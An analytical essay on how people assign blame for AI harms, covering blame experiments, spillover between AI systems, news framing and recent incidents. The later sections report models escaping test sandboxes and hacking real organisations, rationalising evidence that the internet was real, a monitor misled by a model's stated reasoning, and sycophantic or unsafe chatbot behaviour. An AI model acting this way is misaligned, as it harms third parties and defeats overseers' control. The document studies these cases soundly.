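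A later study, with 282 people, varied the abilities of an armed military robot in a scenario where it fatally shot a girl during a raid. The robot received more blame when it had better sensors and less human oversight than when it was simpler (3.53 against 2.95). The officer who had ordered its use received 5.02 and 5.03 in the two versions, and the technical operator received 4.73 and 4.90.

Dawtry and Callan therefore found that people can blame a machine more without blaming the nearby humans less. They did not ask about the manufacturer, the equivalent of Corvane. The safety manager may also have been unusually hard to excuse, because the questions described the manager as directly responsible for employees' safety.

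Carro and Lagnado gave an AI system a much larger role. In their story, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking with a user named Henry Brown. When Brown ordered the hack, blame averaged 47 out of 100 for the AI and 87 for him. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking as the method, the AI's blame rose to 74 and his fell to 50. Brown did something much less serious in the second version, so his lower rating isn't evidence that the AI served as a scapegoat.

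In a third version, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions, and it decided by itself to acquire money and influence. The ratings hardly changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown. Participants still blamed Brown surprisingly heavily for a conversation about his plans, possibly because he was the only human they could rate.

Another study reversed the roles: the AI told Brown to hack the bank, and he did it. The AI's blame for giving the order was 57, compared with 87 for Brown when he gave it. Brown's blame for carrying out the order was 87, compared with 47 for the AI. People evidently blame a human more than an AI for the same act. Users who follow a chatbot's advice might therefore be blamed heavily too, although hacking a bank is a poor comparison for taking a painkiller.

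### Adding the developer

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer whose behaviour closely resembles Corvane's. There were two versions:

- Brown orders the hack. The developer's own tests had already shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but it released the AI anyway, to reach the market quickly and outpace competitors.
- Brown only asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank. The developer had not done enough security testing, and experts say that proper tests could have anticipated the failure.

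The first version had 81 participants and the second 78. The last column shows how likely participants thought the losses would have been without that party's contribution, so a *low* number means they saw the party as necessary for the losses.

| Party | Causality | Blame | Could foresee the harm | Likelihood without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignored warning** | | | | |
| Brown | 86 | 88 | 71 | 59 |
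| AI | 54 | 49 | 53 | 24 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 | 29 |
| **Too little testing** | | | | |
| Brown | 38 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| AI | 73 | 68 | 61 | 19 |
| Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 | 28 |

The developer received very high ratings despite being the party furthest from the hack, although people usually attribute a harm to a cause close to it. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, participants blamed the developer significantly more than the AI. When Brown had ordered the hack, he was the only party they blamed more than the developer. The AI's high autonomy did not stop participants from blaming those behind it, at least when the story described them.

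Participants rated the developer that tested too little 19 points less able to foresee the harm than the one that ignored a warning, but they blamed it no less. This suggests that executives can't easily reduce their company's blame by cancelling tests and then pleading ignorance. But Brown's conduct and the AI's autonomy also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping tests. A fair test would keep the hack the same and vary only what the developer did.

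The last column is relevant to the replaceability argument. Participants thought the losses would have been fairly likely without Brown, perhaps because another user could have made the same request. They still rated his blame at 88 when he had ordered the hack. They seem to have rejected "someone else would have done it" as an excuse, or at least not to have thought of it as one. They thought the losses much less likely without the developer, even in the version that mentioned its competitors. But the question was about this particular hack, and participants may not have considered whether a rival's AI would have robbed a different bank.

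Both versions in the study describe a developer that behaved badly, so the ratings combine the effect of mentioning the developer with the effect of revealing its misconduct. No participant rated a developer that had tested its AI thoroughly and was unlucky. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, and the results do show that people will blame a developer for an autonomous AI's behaviour. But Matthias's gap concerns cases in which nobody could have predicted or controlled the machine, and in the study's scenario experts say that better tests could have caught the problem.

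### Did the developer take blame from the user or from the AI?

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. If that is right, mentioning the developer reduces the blame on other humans more than the blame on the AI. But no single experiment randomly assigned people to a story with or without the developer. The conclusion comes from comparing the fourth study with the second, whose participants were different people, about nine years younger on average.

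The clearest change was in the version where the AI chose to hack the bank. Two other studies used nearly the same story, so we can compare all four.

| Study | Parties rated | Brown's causality | Brown's blame | AI's causality | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Brown, AI | 42 | 45 | 80 | 78 |
| Second | Brown, AI | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| Fourth | Brown, AI, developer | 38 | 36 | 73 | 68 |
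| Fifth | Brown, language model, agentic tool | 25 | 28 | 69 and 78 | 70 and 79 |

From the second study to the fourth, Brown's ratings fell by about 13 points and the AI's by 5 or 6. Only the drops in Brown's ratings were statistically significant, and only barely (*p* = .040 for causality and .044 for blame). A direct test found no significant difference between his drops and the AI's, so the data don't establish that the developer drew blame away from the user rather than from the AI.

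The stories also differed in other ways. In the second study, Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. The fourth study left this out but added that he went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which should have counted against him. The first study mentioned neither the campaign nor the shopping. Compared with that study, Brown's ratings in the study with the developer were 4 points lower for causality and 9 points lower for blame, while the AI's were 7 and 10 points lower. These differences reverse the pattern, but they are rough because the first study had only 50 participants.

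When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer barely changed how much blame he received (87 without the developer, 88 with it). That makes sense, because a company's carelessness does little to excuse someone who tells an AI to rob a bank.

The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, and added no human. Brown's ratings were even lower than in the fourth study, which included the developer. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components. If so, his lower ratings in the fourth study may have had little to do with the developer being a human or a company, since adding any other party might have had a similar effect.

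This fits the idea that each party gets less blame when more parties are involved. Participants rated each party separately, so the drop in blame can't be explained by their having to divide a fixed amount. Corvane might be blamed less if it described its chatbot as a language model, a retrieval system and a safety filter that each contributed to the mistake. However, it was the user who got less blame in these studies, and nobody has tested whether describing the AI as several parts would also reduce blame for its developer.

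Pollsters face a related problem when they ask whom the public wants to hold responsible. Respondents who are asked "Should AI companies be liable for harm their products cause?" are reminded that a company is involved. People who say yes accept the principle, but they might not think of Corvane when they read that a chatbot gave a man bad advice. Answers to a question that offers only "the user" and "the AI" could overstate how much respondents blame the user, as may have happened with Brown. A pollster could learn more by first asking an open question about who was responsible, then listing the developer, the deployer, the user and the regulator.

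## Experiments on moving between one system and AI in general

The statement "AI is giving patients dangerous medical advice" leaves out Corvane and implicates every other company's chatbot. Readers can also generalize in the same way on their own after a report about a single product. *Spillover* is the transfer of a judgment about one AI system to other systems or to AI as a whole. Several experiments have measured it, but none measured how much participants blamed a developer.

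### One algorithm fails, so others probably will

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, as in the real case, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, and the second group rated another person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

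The gap also appeared in a nationally representative American sample and among people who had trained or worked in computing. In another study, participants who scored well on a 16-question test on AI and algorithms generalised about as much as those who scored badly.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise because algorithms seem alike to them. On average, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this type of work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures.

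If so, telling people that algorithms differ should reduce spillover. Some of the 403 participants in the next study read that states hire different contractors, so that their algorithms "share very few similarities". The expectation that another state's algorithm would fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person (4.45 with a similar note about people). But these participants also read that it would be hard to group the algorithms together at all, which comes close to instructing them not to generalise.

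Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much the story changed anyone's mind. Some participants may already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. To limit this problem, Longoni and colleagues told participants in several studies that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong on average, but they did not give separate rates for algorithms and people. The effect of the note that the algorithms came from different contractors is better evidence that the story mattered, because people who simply distrust algorithms would have no obvious reason to trust them more after reading that note.

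In four experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*) also found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones. They give a different explanation, which is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different remedies. A rival of Corvane's that wanted to reassure customers could say its chatbot is a different product, or show that it had learned from Corvane's mistake and tested its own chatbot on warfarin.

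Spillover affects what people say they would do as well as what they expect. Longoni and colleagues asked 201 people who were pregnant or had a child under 18 whether they would apply for a cash benefit if they needed it. Those who had read about another state's faulty algorithm, and whose own state would use an algorithm, were less willing to apply than those who had read the same story about a person. Someone who reads about Corvane might similarly avoid a well-tested chatbot that would have warned her about a dangerous combination of drugs.

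Good experiences also carry over from one task to another, at least within one system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. The customer on warfarin may have trusted the chatbot about ibuprofen partly because it had been good at something else.

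### When the suspicion is reasonable

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people overgeneralise, since these algorithms are built by different contractors and agencies and are unlikely to be similar. That is plausible for algorithms used in government benefits, but chatbots may have more in common. Two pharmacy chains can run their apps on the same developer's model, and different developers often train their models in similar ways. If Tillbrook's main competitor also used Corvane's model, the competitor's customers would be right to worry.

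One of the article's examples is ambiguous. Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored shoppers and wrongly stopped many from returning goods. Customers brought a class action against Best Buy and other retailers that had automated their refund policies. Longoni and colleagues use the case to suggest that one company's faulty AI can harm other companies. But if the other retailers used the same contractor, their customers had a specific reason to sue and weren't generalising about algorithms.

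Whether spillover is an error depends on what the systems share, which a reader of a short news story usually can't tell. A reporter could help by saying which model an app uses and who else uses it, which would give readers a better basis for generalising than "AI" or "Corvane" alone.

### An algorithm, a person or a brand

A supplementary study by Longoni and colleagues, added at a reviewer's suggestion, comes closest to comparing "AI did it" with "a company did it". The 299 participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. They rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to fail, and whether algorithms or people had made the decisions behind the calculations.

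| Who or what failed | Likelihood that another would fail (7 = likely) | Who made the decisions (1 = algorithms, 7 = people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 5.14 | 1.26 |
| A person | 4.46 | 6.78 |
| A brand | 4.21 | 5.97 |

Participants expected failure from another algorithm more than from another person or brand. The difference between the person and the brand could easily be due to chance. Participants saw human decisions behind the brand's failure almost as much as behind the person's, but hardly any behind the algorithm's. This suggests that a company's name leads readers to think of people making choices, which is encouraging for critics who want reporters to name companies.

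This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because participants who read that an algorithm had done the calculations were largely repeating the story when they answered that algorithms had made the decisions. Nobody asked them who had chosen the algorithm, who had failed to check it or who deserved blame, so a participant could answer 1 on that scale and still think the agency's managers should lose their jobs.

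The wording of the rating also changed with the story. Readers of the brand version rated another brand rather than another company's algorithm, so we can't tell whether naming the brand would have made them less suspicious of algorithms in general. The study had no version that named the company and the machine together, such as "Corvane's chatbot", although many news stories would put it that way. A better test would attribute the same bad advice to "a chatbot", "Corvane's chatbot" or "Corvane", then ask all participants about the same rival product.

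### Bad behaviour by one AI

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examines deliberate wrongdoing rather than a mistake such as miscalculating a benefit. Some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupted its coworkers, and many employees got into trouble for poor performance. Other participants read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and did its job. The assistant was either an AI or a human.

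In the first study, 720 people rated an unnamed personal assistant, either a chatbot or a human, and others of the same type. In the second, the assistant was called Ezal, and the 684 participants also rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how likely each was to act immorally.

| Rated by participants | After ordinary behaviour | After misconduct |
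|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| All chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 |
| All human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while one human's misconduct did not significantly lower their opinion of all humans. But people did generalise from one human to a narrower group. Those who read about a bad human personal assistant thought worse of personal assistants as a profession, and this effect was not significantly smaller than the one for chatbots.

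Manoli and colleagues call their result a double standard because people judged AIs more harshly for what one of them had done. The term describes the change in the ratings, not their level. Even after Ezal the AI sabotaged the office, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). They already had a fairly low opinion of humanity, so one more dishonest human worker told them little, while an AI that sabotages its own office is more surprising and perhaps more informative.

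Unlike the first study, the second gave the assistant a name, broadened the group and had everyone rate both humans and AIs, so the results don't show which change stopped the spillover among humans. Spillover among AIs continued despite the name, which suggests that calling a product "ChatGPT" instead of "a chatbot" may not be enough to stop readers from becoming suspicious of other AIs.

### Who bears the cost of carelessness

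Spillover could give developers a bad incentive. If customers respond to Corvane's failure by avoiding all medical chatbots, careful companies also lose customers because Corvane cut its tests, while Corvane keeps the whole benefit of launching early. This is an inference from the experiments. Longoni and colleagues measured expectations of failure, and Manoli and colleagues measured judgments of character. None of the experiments measured blame on developers or how companies respond.

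To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that launching five weeks early is worth $2 million to Corvane, that skipping the tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious failure, and that such a failure would cost the sellers of medical chatbots $50 million in lost business. The expected loss from skipping the tests is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. If Corvane bears all of it, the tests are worth running. If ten companies share it equally, Corvane expects to lose only $500,000, so it gains $1.5 million on average by skipping the tests, while the other nine expect to lose $4.5 million between them. Skipping the tests pays whenever Corvane bears less than 40% of the loss.

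But this calculation is right only if spillover divides a fixed loss. Spillover might instead add to the loss, so that Corvane suffers as much as it would have anyway and its rivals suffer too. That would be unfair to the rivals, but it wouldn't weaken Corvane's incentive to be careful. The two possibilities resemble forced allocation and separate ratings, and the experiments don't show which is correct. To find out, researchers would have to compare opinions of Corvane among readers who generalise and readers who don't.

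Manoli and colleagues' figures suggest that people still distinguish the culprit from AIs in general. After Ezal the AI's misconduct, its rating rose by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general rose by 1.10, about two fifths as much. But those participants had an individual culprit to rate. The sentence "AI is giving patients dangerous medical advice" doesn't identify one, so a reader who has never heard of Corvane can only lower her opinion of AI in general.

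A failure can also lead to lawsuits, as well as harming a company's reputation. The customer on warfarin will sue Corvane or Tillbrook, not their competitors, so any damages fall on the companies involved even when the bad publicity affects others too. The incentive is therefore strongest where lawsuits are unlikely, for instance because each person's loss is small or nobody can prove what caused it.

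Careful companies could support a testing rule that binds everyone, since they lose money when a rival is careless. They could also tell customers that their product is different, as the note about contractors did in Longoni and colleagues' study. But Corvane could say the same about its own chatbot, so the message helps customers only if the company publishes evidence, such as test results, that they or a regulator can check.

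A company could instead promise human supervision. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, people read that one state's algorithm had failed, then rated the likelihood of mistakes in a second state. They rated it 5.39 if the second state's algorithm made the final decision and 4.30 if it only assisted a person who did. The lower rating may be sensible when the person has time to check. But if the person is a pharmacist with several hundred flagged conversations per shift, the promise would reassure customers without protecting them much, and the pharmacist could be blamed for mistakes.

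Customers sometimes forgive a brand more readily when an algorithm caused the error, so a company may benefit from blaming its algorithm. Together with spillover, this suggests that saying "our AI made a mistake" might make people less critical of Corvane but more suspicious of everyone else's AI. No experiment has measured both effects at once.

### Starting from the general problem

News can also begin with the wider problem and leave readers to work out what it implies for a particular case. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar ran a series of experiments on how this choice in television news affects whom viewers hold responsible. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he called a report *episodic* if it concentrated on a particular case and *thematic* if it presented the issue as a general condition with its background. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family that can't pay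 its heating bill, while a thematic one might cover the poverty rate and cuts to welfare programmes.

The experiments covered crime, poverty and unemployment, among other issues. As Springer and Harwood summarise them, people who saw thematic coverage attributed responsibility to society, including failed government programmes and economic conditions. When the news showed particular poor people, viewers were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their own poverty. In a later article, Iyengar argued that television's reliance on episodic stories weakens accountability, because viewers lose sight of how political leaders' actions or inaction contribute to a problem.

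Iyengar's results seem to favour general descriptions of AI harms, but the individual in his poverty stories was the person suffering. The equivalent in the warfarin case is the customer, so an episodic report about his nine days in hospital might lead readers to ask why he trusted an app. A report on how Corvane's executives cut the tests would also be about a particular case, but it would focus on the executives, so Iyengar's results don't imply that it would protect Corvane from blame.

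A general description also isn't always thematic in Iyengar's sense. "AI is giving patients dangerous medical advice" is broad but gives no background, such as the lack of a law on drug-interaction tests or a shortage of regulators to check them. A report with that background could lead readers to hold legislators more responsible and see Corvane as one company among many, or it could make Corvane look worse, as context did for the driver in the German study of crash reports.

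Iyengar's experiments also come from a time when most Americans got their news from a few television networks. Their main lesson for AI is that people can hold government more responsible when the news gives them a wider view. Whether they then hold the victim or the company less responsible will probably depend on what else the story includes.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

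The broadest warnings about AI are that it could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru have objected that these warnings distract from what companies are already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of that objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, read about AI's benefits, or read nothing.

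The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants considered these harms much more likely than catastrophes, regardless of which headlines they had read.

One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (*p* = .051). In the third experiment, which had more participants, the estimate was 0.11 points higher. Judging from the published figures, its 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.2 to an increase of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

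These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about biased or misleading AI. But they measured how concerned readers were, not whom they held responsible. A reader can stay just as worried about bad medical advice while becoming more inclined to blame "AI" for it, or less inclined to ask what Corvane did. Hoes and Gilardi varied the type of danger but didn't vary whether the text named a company or its decisions.

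Survey respondents can also say they are worried about two risks without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing on human extinction could still displace one on pharmacy chatbots even if the public would like both. Rankings would be a somewhat stricter test, since moving one risk up pushes another down. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two experiments, but their article focuses on the separate ratings. Testing whether warnings of catastrophe distract journalists and legislators would require records of what they covered, debated and passed before and after such warnings became common.

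## How recent incidents were explained

Researchers know what caused the harm in their experiments because they invent the scenarios, but after a real incident the first explanation usually comes from the company. Reporters base their headlines on it, and a fuller account may follow weeks later or never. Explanations changed this way after AI models entered other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, after a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT died in 2025, and after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people.

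### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a related incident on 4 August, and Meta confirmed one of its own the next day. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

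In Anthropic's tests, Claude had to hack a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning.

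In that July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and set-up around a model. The company said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything it found was part of the exercise.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. Anthropic described the faults as biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The company also said it should not have made strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

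The new explanation rests on experiments in which researchers went back to points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. Stronger evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in 67% after researchers added a record showing that the business was real and several years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7 responded to being told what it was allowed to do. The original instructions hadn't stated which systems were part of the exercise.

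Both the open connection and the models' conduct were therefore causes. Anthropic thinks that nothing would have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet as intended. But the open connection can't explain why models behaved differently once they were online. When researchers re-ran the step where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time and Mythos 5 only 23% of the time. These re-runs covered a single step, and Opus 5, the newer model, didn't always do so well. It almost never held back at a similar point in the research model's run.

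Anthropic's accounts describe several of its own decisions. It ran the models without the filters that protect its public products because it wanted to measure what they could do. It did not check every route to the internet beforehand, and nobody monitored the tests as they ran. Earlier, the company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises in which the tasks were impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

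That is the closest real counterpart here to Corvane's dropped medical tests, though Corvane didn't look and Anthropic misjudged what it saw. Anthropic also had some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

Meta gave a much shorter explanation. It attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had "inadvertently" given a model internet access, and promised a full account after an investigation. In its July report, Anthropic listed checks that both it and Irregular could have made, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular may well have made the error Meta described, but readers couldn't tell from Meta's statement whether anyone at Meta had checked the connection or watched the test.

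After the incidents, Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, set requirements for outside testers, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, and its *System Card* (2026) for its next models cites the incidents as the reason.

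### What the headlines did with it

Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, presents the AI as the agent but also names its developer. So does a headline quoted by Willison (2026), "Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google's AI". Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) gives both causes, the AI's action and the misconfiguration, but the noun "misconfiguration" leaves out who misconfigured what.

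A report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) first says that Meta's model accessed the internet "on its own", then explains that a testing error had let it in. "On its own" is true in the sense that no person directed the model, but a reader who stops there will probably picture the model breaking in. OpenAI's models did overcome a barrier, while Anthropic's and Meta's used a connection that people had left open. Both CNN's report and the Journal-Constitution's use the phrase "going rogue", which obscures this difference.

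The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which uses an AI system to write its summaries, has two entries that apparently describe the same Meta incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor, and reports that the model altered another company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the *model* as "misconfigured" and reports that no damage occurred, and its summary does not mention Irregular. A researcher counting causes in such a database could record one event twice, once as a contractor's error and once as a defective product.

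The AISI incident also produced very different headlines. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* names no company, while iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* names both the company and the model. AISI tested seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by one model. The iTnews headline is more informative, although it omits AISI's role in deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters.

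A headline can also describe one company's failure in terms of AI in general. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) starts with Claude and generalizes to AI. The incidents are enough to show that AI can rationalize real-world harm, but not how often other developers' models do it.

### An agreeable update and a teenager's death

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its explanation, the company focused on its own decisions, including adding a new reward based on users' ratings and releasing the update despite testers' doubts. The BBC's headline was "Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled", and TechCrunch's was "OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT 'too sycophant-y'". Both headlines present the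 update as the cause of the behaviour. Because people make updates, this wording points readers towards a human decision more than "ChatGPT flattered its users" would. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when its numerical tests looked good.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and came to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The case is separate from the sycophancy episode, although both involve GPT-4o and a chatbot that agreed too readily. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the April update, so if the product contributed to his death, earlier decisions about it must have mattered.

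The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch the model before a Google event in May 2024. If that is right, the case resembles Corvane's quite closely.

OpenAI gave two explanations, three months apart. On the day of the lawsuit, it wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. In its November reply to the court, it attributed the harm, to the extent that anything could be called its cause, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It added that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help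 more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

These explanations are compatible, since a safeguard can weaken and a user can also push past it, but they raise different questions. The August statement describes a weakness in the product that could affect anyone who talks to it for long enough, and people in distress are especially likely to do that. The November reply focuses on one boy's conduct and puts him in the position of the nearest human in Elish's crumple zone. However, defendants usually list every available defence in a reply, partly because they can lose any they leave out, so the document is weak evidence of what people at OpenAI thought had happened.

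Headlines reflected whichever document was newest. In August the New York Times used "A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In," which mentions neither OpenAI nor its decisions and gives the chatbot a human role by calling it a "friend". The Guardian's November headline, "ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology", presents the company as acting, but only by blaming someone. Neither headline mentions the alleged week of testing. OpenAI added parental controls that September and began working on estimating users' ages.

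### An apology from Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network. In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's image generator a "spicy" setting that allowed sexual content. In late December X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, without the poster's permission. People used Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results in its public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

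On 31 December a user asked Grok to write a heartfelt apology for an image of two young girls. Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident and that xAI was reviewing the matter. Over the next few days, news reports quoted the chatbot's posts much as they would a company spokesman. One Reuters headline began "Grok says" and attributed the images to "safeguard lapses". Reporters who asked xAI for comment received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", so the chatbot's posts were often the only statements available to quote.

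Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out at the time that Grok had also written a defiant non-apology when another user asked for one. The apology was therefore evidence of what the first user had requested. It wasn't evidence that anybody at xAI regretted anything, or even that a review was under way, because Grok could have written that sentence whether or not it was true. The apology didn't meet Bovens's definition of accountability either, because Grok has nothing to lose and a court or regulator can't usefully question it about xAI's decisions.

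In July, Anthropic mistakenly relied on Claude's written reasoning to explain Claude's behaviour. One of its monitoring systems had the same problem when the company later ran it on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the system flagged about half of them.

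Musk's explanation focused on users. In early January he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The people who asked for these images deserve blame, most of all those who asked for images of children. But X and xAI decided how easy it would be to make such requests and whose pictures Grok would accept. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later, while regulators in several countries were investigating, it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Both changes were to the product, which suggests the company could have made them earlier.

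### Kelley's test

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people find causes by noticing what varies with an effect. Suppose Anna laughs at a comedian. If the whole audience laughs and Anna rarely laughs at other comedians, the comedian is probably funny. If nobody else laughs and Anna laughs at everyone, the cause is more likely to be something about Anna. If she laughs tonight but sat through the same act in silence last week, something about tonight probably matters. Kelley called these three kinds of information "consensus", "distinctiveness" and "consistency".

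An adapted version for AI harms asks whether a failure occurs across developers, across one developer's models, and over time.

| Where the failure occurs | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| In several developers' systems under similar conditions | Something they share, such as a training method, a supplier, a missing rule or competition |
| In most of one developer's models but few of its competitors' | That developer's usual practices |
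| In one model | Decisions about that model |
| Only for a limited time | Whatever changed when it started and when it stopped |

The April update is the easiest case. The excessive flattery began with the update and receded when OpenAI withdrew it, so something in the update almost certainly caused it. However, ChatGPT was already somewhat sycophantic, and so were its competitors. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found the tendency in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that agree with them. "AI flatters its users" is therefore a fair description of the general tendency, while the April incident can fairly be described as OpenAI releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users more.

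Whether the Grok case reflects a problem with AI generally or with its developer depends on which failure is meant. Days before the scandal, Wired reported that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, so several developers had a problem with such images. But only X and xAI put an editing button on other people's pictures and posted the results publicly beneath them, which helps explain the scale of the scandal.

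The test is of little use in explaining why Adam Raine died, because it needs repeated observations and his death was a single event. Kelley later described how, in such cases, people tend to give a possible cause less weight when they can see another plausible one. OpenAI's mention of Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts invites readers to discount the product's role in this way. But a product can make things worse for someone already vulnerable, so one cause doesn't rule out the other. Researchers can test whether safeguards weaken during long conversations by studying thousands of them. If safeguards weaken with many different users, the fault is in the product, though that still wouldn't prove what happened in one conversation.

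### Shared causes and one developer's choices

Kelley's first question seems to point to a shared cause for the test incidents. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real systems within a few months, during similar exercises. Three companies are unlikely to have made the same unusual mistake independently.

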